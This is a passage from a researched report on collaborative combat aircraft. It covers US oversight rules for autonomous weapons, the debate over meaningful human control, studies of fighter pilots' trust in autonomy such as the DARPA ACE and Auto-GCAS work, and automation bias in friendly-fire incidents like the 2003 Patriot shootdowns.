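So far, Congress has mostly demanded information. The Pentagon must report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, it must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, explaining the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The rule covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by issuing a new directive. But the 30-day period means a CCA could use a mode allowed by a waiver in combat before any legislator heard of it.

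The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further in its draft defence bill for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would write the review process into law, require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, and create a central record of failures and near misses. The committee also supported the technology, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. As of the summer, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

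Two of the Senate's requirements would be difficult for CCAs to meet. The first is a fail-safe that enables manual control. Nobody can fly a CCA by hand, so the Air Force would have to argue that a recall order is enough. The second is a means of intervention, and the bill would have to make clear whether one that fails under jamming is acceptable. A record of near misses would be immediately useful, because there is no public count of how often autonomous aircraft request or attempt the wrong shot. The bill would also add work for the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

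### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners consider "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak and want "meaningful human control" instead. The British organisation Article 36 popularised that phrase in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition either, but its supporters generally mean that a person should understand what a weapon will do, decide on the particular attack, and be able to stop it.

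The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues that people have to apply that law and only they can judge whether an attack is lawful, yet the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and on those that target people. For the rest, it recommended limits on what they may attack, for how long, over how large an area and how many times, and on their use where civilians are present. It also said people should be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time. Campaigners also object on moral grounds that a machine shouldn't decide to kill someone because sensor data match a profile.

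The United States holds that the right amount of human involvement varies. A US government paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions within one weapon. For example, a ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles has no time to approve each interception, and requiring them to do so could get them killed. Another American paper from 2018 argued that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less danger to civilians; if so, more human control could sometimes lead to more civilian deaths.

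That argument depends on how well the machine performs, and nobody has published figures on that for CCAs. A standard that changes with every context is also hard to violate. The term "control", however, can overstate the person's role, since a pilot with a veto may have no sound basis for deciding when to use it.

For CCAs, the two standards differ less in practice than the slogans suggest. An attack on a single aircraft the pilot has just selected could satisfy either one. The pre-authorised radar attack, in an empty area, could meet the ICRC's limits on target, place and time, but nobody can supervise it or intervene once the link fails. Senior officials could still approve the weapon under the American directive. The ICRC would presumably object to sending it where the enemy is likely to jam the link, but the Air Force expects to need it there.

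American allies have chosen wording between the two. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that British policy promises "meaningful human control" but achieves it through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 countries supported meaningful human control, but Australia, which makes the MQ-28, was not among them. These differences could be awkward when allies share aircraft. If an American pilot took over an allied CCA in flight, the two air forces would need to agree in advance whose rules governed what the aircraft could attack after losing contact.

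### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so any one country can block them. The group of experts working on the subject was told to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, which meant it could write rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

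Stop Killer Robots (2026), an alliance of campaign groups, urged governments to use the November conference to start negotiating a binding protocol. According to a philanthropic group quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), Brazil, Ireland and Norway led the effort, and the United States, Russia, India and Israel were among the main opponents.

Governments were due to decide the matter at that conference. Two months earlier, The Express Tribune reported that Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, had accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the experts' text. A protocol would bind only the countries that joined it, so the United States could decline to join and keep following its own directive.

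## Do pilots trust autonomous aircraft?

Fighter pilots have largely come to trust one automated system that takes control of their own jets, after about thirty years of development and several more in service. There is much less evidence about whether they trust CCAs. Researchers have measured trust in simulators and in jets with a safety pilot aboard, but nobody appears to have published measurements from pilots supervising real CCAs. Officers who discuss CCAs publicly mostly describe what it would take for pilots to trust them.

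A pilot who distrusts a CCA may check it constantly, taking attention from the fighter and the other CCAs, or may leave it out of the fight. Too much trust causes different errors, which the next section covers.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 called it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust therefore differs from reliance, which is behaviour. A pilot might rely on a CCA without trusting it if no other aircraft is close enough to help.

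Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. It can also be specific to one function. A pilot may have good reason to trust a CCA to patrol an area but not to tell a bomber from an airliner, and a single trust rating for the aircraft would hide that difference.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents Okamura and Yamada's simple test for miscalibrated trust. The test uses three probabilities: the machine's real chance of success at a task (P-auto), the person's estimate of that chance (P-trust), and the person's own chance of success without the machine (P-man).

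too much trust: P-trust > P-man > P-auto

too little trust: P-trust < P-man < P-auto

Suppose a pilot would succeed at an intercept 70% of the time and thinks the CCA would succeed 80% of the time. If the CCA's real rate is 60%, the pilot trusts it too much and will give the job to the worse performer. If the pilot estimates 65% and the real rate is 85%, the pilot trusts it too little. A pilot who estimates 75% when the real rate is 95% is also wrong, but the test does not count this error because the pilot still chooses the better performer.

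The test is harder to use with a CCA than with an autopilot. Nobody can fly the CCA by hand, so P-man has to be the pilot's chance of doing the job with the fighter, and using the fighter would put the pilot in more danger. Engineers can estimate P-auto by simulating an intercept a thousand times, but the estimate may be badly wrong against an enemy with a new jammer.

### What pilots say, do and show

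Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they ask pilots about it, watch what pilots do, or record how their bodies respond. These methods often produce different results, and each result could reflect something other than trust.

| Measure | Possible sign of trust | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A high rating | The pilot remembers the flight inaccurately, or wants the project to succeed |
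| Takeovers | The pilot rarely takes control | The pilot isn't paying attention, or has orders to let the software continue |
| Gaze | The pilot seldom checks on the software | Another task is more urgent |
| Heart rate | A slow, steady pulse | The aircraft is flying gently |
| Workload | The pilot is not working hard | This part of the flight is easy |

Questionnaires are cheap and let pilots report their trust directly. But a pilot who completes one after landing gives a single answer for a flight in which trust may have risen and fallen several times. The answers may also reveal little about behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four computer tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither their general willingness to trust technology nor their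 ratings after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on.

The aviators in that experiment also used the automation about equally whether its accuracy was set at 70% or 90%. Task type and workload were better predictors of use. Aviators more often handed over tasks that needed constant attention, and were more likely to accept the software's prompts when they were busy. The trials lasted only about five minutes, so the aviators may not have noticed the difference in accuracy, and with only 17 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. Still, the result casts doubt on using questionnaires to predict how pilots will use CCAs.

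Asking people to rate their trust during the task may help. Hartzler, a researcher at the defence company CAE USA, tested such a rating and found that people more often behaved in ways that indicated high trust when they reported high trust.

Behaviour has the advantage that it affects the mission directly. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes the main behavioural measure in DARPA's dogfighting research, which adapts a figure used for self-driving cars:

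time per disengagement = time under software control ÷ number of times the pilot takes over

If a pilot takes over from the autonomous system three times in an hour, the score is 20 minutes per disengagement. This measure counts all takeovers equally, so one that prevents a collision lowers the score as much as one made in needless alarm. The supervisor of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has no control stick, so the nearest equivalents to a takeover would be recalling the aircraft, changing its task or refusing its request to fire.

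Bodily measures are continuous and don't interrupt the pilot, but a racing heart may come from fear, effort or a hard turn. Ranes and colleagues left these measures out of their analysis of trust because they regarded them as signs of stress. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines how workload depends on factors such as the distance between two fighting aircraft and their relative positions. These factors change every few seconds in a dogfight, whether or not the pilot trusts the software.

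Testing many bodily signals at once can produce false positives. *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) compared about 300 variables with soldiers' trust ratings in an armoured-vehicle simulator. Heart rate, breathing, brain signals, pupil size and gaze were among those related to trust in the automated systems. At the usual 5% threshold, however, about 15 of 300 variables would appear significant by chance even if none were related to trust. Crowell and colleagues called their analysis exploratory, and the signals it identified should be tested again.

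### Nine pilots in live dogfights

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to build software that could dogfight and to find out whether pilots would trust it. The software was meant to fly the pilot's own jet through the fight while the pilot managed the wider battle.

The first public event was AlphaDogfight, an August 2020 competition in which software from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials*, it was meant to test whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. The winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, attributes the win to the program's better aiming and decisions. Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who had managed ACE, also told Aerospace Testing International that earlier programs had often failed when moved from simulation to real aircraft, because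 they depended on quirks of the simulator. A pilot who knew about those failures would have had good reason not to trust the winning program fully.

The researchers wanted to measure trust in the air before the software was ready to control a jet, so they used two-seat L-29 trainers at the University of Iowa. The software generated the control inputs, and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out but could ignore any dangerous command. The evaluation pilot in the back felt real turns and saw a real opponent, and the AI appeared to be flying.

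*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a live-flight experiment with nine evaluation pilots. In each of nine short scenarios based on realistic operations, the pilots worked on a mission-management task while monitoring software that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload in real time and performance on the management task.

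They derived three possible indicators of trust:

- whether and when the pilot disengaged the software
- the cross-check ratio, based on how the pilot divided attention between checking the software and the other task
- the pilot's workload during the fight

Highland and colleagues checked these indicators against conventional questionnaires and concluded that the indicators could measure potential signs of trust in real time. They described this as the first such measurement in live flight under realistic combat scenarios. The method is a useful advance, especially because the pilots were doing real tasks in moving aircraft.

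But the experiment did not establish whether the pilots trusted the software the right amount. Highland and colleagues wrote that future work still had to determine whether the measured trust was appropriate, too high or too low. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* likewise reports that the next step after ACE's first phase was to compare pilots' trust with what the dogfighting software could do. In Taylor's terms, the researchers had estimated P-trust but had not compared it with P-auto, so they could not tell whether a pilot who ignored the software for two minutes was showing good judgment or taking a serious risk.

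If every pilot flew every vignette, the experiment produced 81 short fights from only nine people. Repeated flights can show how one pilot's attention changes, but they reveal much less about how pilots differ. The Air Force Test Pilot School paid for the research and supplied the evaluation pilots. Test pilots routinely assess unfinished aircraft, so they may be quicker than a squadron pilot to notice a fault, or more willing to let an odd manoeuvre continue. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

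The experiment may also overstate how calmly a pilot would sit behind software with full control, because a pilot who knows that a competent safety pilot is holding the stick has less to fear. On the other hand, software flying the pilot's own jet threatens the pilot's life more directly than a CCA several kilometres away. The cross-check ratio also doesn't transfer easily to CCAs, because the back-seat pilots could judge the software by looking out of the window, while a CCA's supervisor usually sees only symbols on a display.

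The Iowa work continued with a follow-up trust event that DARPA held in simulators in January 2023. In 2024, two L-29s went to Edwards Air Force Base for Have Fortitude, a project on developing trust in autonomy. Kohler describes the project in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines how to guide a pilot's attention between the software and other tasks. In May 2026, the Operator Performance Laboratory (2026), the Iowa group that flies the L-29s, reported a test closer to CCA supervision. The crew of one aircraft used a tablet to command two stand-ins for CCAs, which patrolled, engaged virtual threats and returned to base.

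### The X-62A and its safety switch

AI software first flew the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and run experimental flight software, in December 2022. In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 under AI control in tests over Edwards. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air.

The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks in which the jets flew nose to nose. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

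Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* adds that the X-62A never broke the human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video, and that officials refused to reveal how often the AI won. Pilots deciding whether to trust the AI can therefore learn from the tests that it flew safely, but they have no public basis for judging whether it fought well.

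The absence of takeovers is encouraging but limited evidence, because the campaign included only 21 test flights. Even if all 21 had been dogfights with identical software, a record of no takeovers would be statistically compatible with pilots needing to take over on about one flight in eight. But the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to the software during the campaign, sometimes producing a new version within a day.

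The X-62A also has protections that a production CCA won't have. Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* that the jet's limits are set so that the aircraft and its safety crew "are never really at risk", even when immature software performs poorly. These limits make the jet well suited to testing, but a safety pilot who leaves the AI engaged may be trusting them, and the switch that disengages it, more than the AI itself.

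Unlike the X-62A's safety pilots, a CCA's supervisor sits in a different aircraft, can't feel a strange vibration or a late turn, and can intervene only through a radio link. The X-62A flights therefore mainly show that AI can fly a fighter safely in close combat under expert observation. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes later tests of AI that tries to evade missiles.

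Javorsek sees the shortage of flying hours as the underlying problem. Car companies tested thousands of vehicles over hundreds of millions of miles with a person ready to intervene. When Javorsek spoke in 2022, air combat software had only one aircraft, the X-62A, and very few flying hours. Javorsek cites an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The proposed solution was to fit whole squadrons of crewed aircraft with autonomy so that pilots could watch it work every day.

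### The system that pulls up by itself

The best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which whole squadrons use. When it predicts that a fighter is about to hit the ground, it takes control, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In these crashes, the pilot has often passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up.

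The automatic ground collision avoidance system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), although pilots could hardly dispute the need for it. Engineers had been developing it since at least 1983. Their main difficulty was making it act early enough to save the aircraft without interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the engineers handled this. Test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which revealed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. These flights gave the engineers a nuisance budget, which is the interval between two moments:

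nuisance budget = last moment when a full-strength pull-up clears the ground − first moment when the pilot would no longer find a pull-up annoying

If pilots accept an automatic pull-up only in the 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, a system that acts two seconds before that moment would annoy a pilot who was about to turn away anyway. Earlier systems relied on height above the ground, which is a poor guide to when to pull up because 300 metres is plenty in level flight but far too little in a steep dive.

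False alarms matter because they can far outnumber real saves even when they are rare. If 600 jets each flew 200 times a year and the system pulled up needlessly once in every 1,000 flights, pilots across the fleet would experience 120 false pull-ups a year. There have been roughly one or two real saves a year. Nearly every pull-up that pilots heard about would therefore be false, even though the system worked properly on 99.9% of flights.

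Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably, and it pulled up as they would have, with wings level and at 5 g. Two arrows on the display moved toward each other as the danger grew, so the pilots knew when the system was about to act. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly lower than before.

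These pilots had unusually good evidence that the system was reliable. Air Combat Command states that testing, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, also examines how the culture and organisation around the test pilots affected their trust. Fifteen people who had worked closely with the system were hardly typical of the pilots who would later fly with it.

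The Air Force began installing Auto-GCAS in September 2014, which let researchers study ordinary squadrons. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with operational F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service. Pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it appropriately, though they stayed somewhat sceptical. They tended to blame faults on hardware, and reports of saved lives increased their trust. They said an activation didn't damage a pilot's reputation, which the researchers hadn't expected. Some indicated that the arrows could change how they flew, as Lyons and colleagues had feared.

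Only about 12% of the 142 operational F-16 pilots in an online survey had experienced an activation. Most of the others must have formed their opinions from training, stories and the system's reputation. Pilots who considered the system useful also reported using it more, but the survey can't establish which came first.

The pilots saved by automatic ground collision avoidance are probably the best argument for trusting it, and the saves are easy to verify. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, probably as of a later date. One of those pilots, a trainee from an allied country, lost consciousness in an F-16 and later met test crews, as Thuloweit recounts in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

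Such clear evidence will be hard to get for CCAs. Auto-GCAS has one task, acts for a few seconds, and succeeds if the aircraft misses the ground. A CCA makes many different decisions over an hour or more, and a pilot may never learn whether a contact it ignored was an enemy. The equivalent of a nuisance pull-up might be an unnecessary request for approval, or an attack the CCA breaks off for no good reason. Engineers could find out how many of these errors pilots will tolerate, much as they did with the nuisance budget, but they are unlikely to have thirty years to do it.

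### How trust changes during a flight

How much trust a pilot needs also depends on what could go wrong. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) re-examined about 200 hours of tests with a two-seat light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two pilots and three engineers reviewed video and flight data, then estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated the threshold, the trust they had needed to leave the system in control. A pilot takes over when the threshold rises above their trust.

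Suppose a pilot takes over whenever trust in the system is below a threshold, and that trust stays at 0.7. If the threshold is 0.4 in level flight and 0.8 near the runway, the pilot leaves the system alone in level flight but takes over near the runway. An observer who counted only takeovers would wrongly conclude that trust had fallen.

Thresholds for trusting the system were highest during landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged it. Trust grew slowly in cruise, because the system held its course more precisely and flew more smoothly than the pilot. On the ground, the pilot sometimes took over simply out of impatience with how gently the system taxied. Pilots were also more willing to perform violent test maneuvers by hand than to let the system do them, even though they knew it could control the maneuvers more finely.

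The difference between trust and threshold probably applies to CCAs too. A pilot might happily leave one to patrol an empty area but watch it closely once it requests permission to fire. The evidence is thin, though, and Wang and colleagues' numbers are more useful as an illustration than as measurements. Five people reconstructed their feelings after the event. Most of the researchers worked for Ribbit, which makes the system, and one had helped develop the model of trust they used. The researchers also acknowledge that the flights were not designed to study trust.

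### When one of four aircraft misbehaves

A CCA pilot also has to decide whether one aircraft's mistake is a reason to trust the others less. Slides hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice in which errors by an unreliable aid lowered people's trust in reliable ones. Researchers call this contagion, or the pull-down effect.

The simulator experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four CCAs was partly a test of this effect. Dolan reports that an unreliable CCA did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. Giving the aircraft different names and suggesting that their abilities differed had no clear effect. Joseph Lyons, who led the experiment, found no evidence that a bad experience with one aircraft "contaminates" opinions of similar ones, but warned that it was a single study with a small sample.

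A fault in one CCA is sometimes a good reason to distrust the others, because they run the same software. After a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, General Atomics stopped flying the type until it had corrected the autopilot. A pilot whose first CCA misidentifies an airliner should likewise suspect the other three, at least until someone knows the cause. It would be useful if pilots could set aside one damaged CCA and keep using the rest, but the experiment didn't settle whether they can distinguish a fault in one aircraft from a fault in all of them.

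### What aviators say about uncrewed wingmen

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that Gen. Mark Kelly insisted fighter pilots must be completely satisfied that CCAs are trustworthy and safe to fly with, or they would resist the technology. Kelly led Air Combat Command until shortly before the X-62A results became public. Valpiani told the magazine that human-piloted F-16s and F/A-18s had already had dozens of mid-air collisions in recent decades.

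Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a Navy officer who teaches fighter tactics, says in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that aviators must be able to trust drones as much as their human counterparts. TWZ notes that members of the Air Force and Marine Corps have made similar comments. In *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, Losey (2022) summarises the conditions set by Penney, the former F-16 pilot: the autonomy must work as intended, pilots must keep control in a chaotic battle, and operators must take part in development from an early stage.

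These commanders, instructors and analysts agree on what pilots need, but their comments don't show how many pilots would trust a CCA today. A junior pilot with doubts about an expensive programme has little reason to share them with a reporter. More encouragingly, Col. Helfrich described pilots who asked for less information after watching the software succeed, although they had watched it in simulation.

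Trusting a CCA as much as a human wingman may also be the wrong goal. Pilots learn what to expect from a human wingman by training with them and discussing mistakes after each flight, and the wingman usually behaves much the same way a month later. A software update can change overnight how a CCA handles an intercept. A pilot who had flown with the old version for a year would have good reason to trust it, but that experience might not predict how the new version behaves.

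No CCA has fought in a war, so there is no evidence about how much pilots trust them when an enemy is trying to kill the pilot. Fear could make a pilot check the aircraft more often, or the pilot could hand over everything because there is no time to check. The aviators in the Army experiment accepted more prompts when they were busy, which slightly favours the second possibility, but they were at a desk with a joystick and a mouse, in no danger.

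Large exercises could provide better evidence before then. An air force could let ordinary squadron pilots choose whether to send a CCA or do each task themselves, then compare their choices with how often the CCA succeeded. The air force would need to include pilots who didn't volunteer for the CCA programme and record when pilots left the CCA behind.

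## When do supervisors rely too much on the machine?

Supervisors rely too much on a machine when they depend on it more than its reliability warrants. When a machine is nearly always right, checking it rarely changes the result, so overreliance often goes unnoticed until the machine makes a mistake that a person could have caught. The best-documented military cases come from ground-based air defence. In 2003, American crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their computers reported incoming missiles.

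### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. Suppose a CCA labels a contact as hostile and requests permission to fire, while the pilot's own radar shows the contact climbing slowly away from a civilian airport. A complacent pilot no longer checks the radar when requests come in. A pilot with automation bias may notice the slow climb and approve the shot anyway, because the label seems conclusive.

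Researchers call following a machine's bad advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm an error of omission. A pilot makes an error of omission if a CCA fails to report an enemy fighter and the pilot doesn't check the radar, where the fighter could have been seen. Requiring a person to approve every shot can catch only errors of commission.

A supervisor can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a person monitoring several things should check the most reliable ones least often, and will sometimes miss a failure even with a sensible plan. A pilot who ignores a CCA for two minutes while dodging a missile has probably made the right choice. Accident investigators rarely have the data to distinguish such a choice from neglect.

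### Why a reliable machine gets less attention

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and traced both complacency and bias to how people divide their attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one. Both problems affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training didn't fix them.

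In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability varied. People who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures, so the busy participants missed them because their attention was divided, not because they lacked skill.

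The same could happen gradually to a pilot with CCAs. If the first two hundred requests to fire are sound, each check takes a few seconds and finds nothing wrong. The pilot also has a fighter to fly, so the checks might get shorter and eventually stop, and sooner under time pressure. When a wrong request does arrive, the pilot will also have had no practice at recognising one.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

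The Patriot is the US Army's main air defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, not the aircraft itself.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, afterwards led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance.

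#### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards a base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that a Patriot computer matched the jet's flight path to its stored description of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The description was broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world.

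The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The target was an aircraft, and their missile killed its pilot and navigator.

The board found that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and people who believe a missile is about to hit them have little reason to wait. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

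Of the eight contributory factors the British board listed, only the one covering firing doctrine and training directly concerns trust. Most of the others left the crew with little to check the symbol against:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
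- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider air picture.
- Planners had set the aircraft's return route without allowing for where the Patriots were and where they could shoot.

The crew did make one check, the IFF query, and its result supported the wrong answer.

#### The F/A-18

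After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement. On 2 April, with this precaution in place, a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

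The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, one of two accounts of how the jet was shot down. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the other groups more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the operators were all interpreting output from similar equipment and two of the three groups had already exchanged reports.

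Hawley attributes the shooting to electromagnetic interference that created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

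The two versions differ on whether anyone meant to launch. Hawley's version explains the false identification, which Central Command's summary left out, and his team had read documents from the boards of inquiry. If his version is right, the step that commanders had added to give people more control caused the launch. The same mistake could happen with a CCA if the supervising pilot selected "weapons ready" as a precaution and the software treated that as approval to fire.

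#### How much trust explains

Hawley's 2007 report describes a Patriot culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. The crews had also practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had declined, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

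Hawley calls this overreliance automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. That seems fair, because a cognitive bias only partly explains why soldiers trust a machine their instructors told them to trust.

The figures from the Defense Science Board (2005) reveal another trap. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is one in about 20,000, which sounds excellent. But the share of engagements that were wrong was much higher:

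share wrong = wrong engagements ÷ all engagements = 2 ÷ 11 = 18%

The crew needed to know how often a missile symbol meant an actual missile. Even rare errors can cause a large share of alarms when real threats are rarer, as with false pull-ups by the ground collision avoidance system. A CCA searching for a few enemy fighters among friendly jets and airliners would have the same problem.

The board also blamed the IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and poor data sharing between air defence units. It thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for that war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

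### The Navy's approach

The US Navy's Aegis system can detect, classify and engage air threats much as the Patriot does. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army used the Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 manual, the Navy warned that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be malfunctioning.

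More human involvement didn't prevent the worst accident. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

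The comparison shows that services with similar equipment can develop different habits, but it covers too few accidents, in settings too different, to show which service's habits are safer. The 1991 manual also came three years after the Vincennes shooting, so it can't show how that crew was trained. Although the manual encouraged scepticism, it required sailors to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time was short and no correct IFF reply came.

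In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first missile hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, who were attacking the ships that night. The cruiser's IFF and datalink had been failing for weeks, but the inquiry found an "expectation and false belief" that they were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

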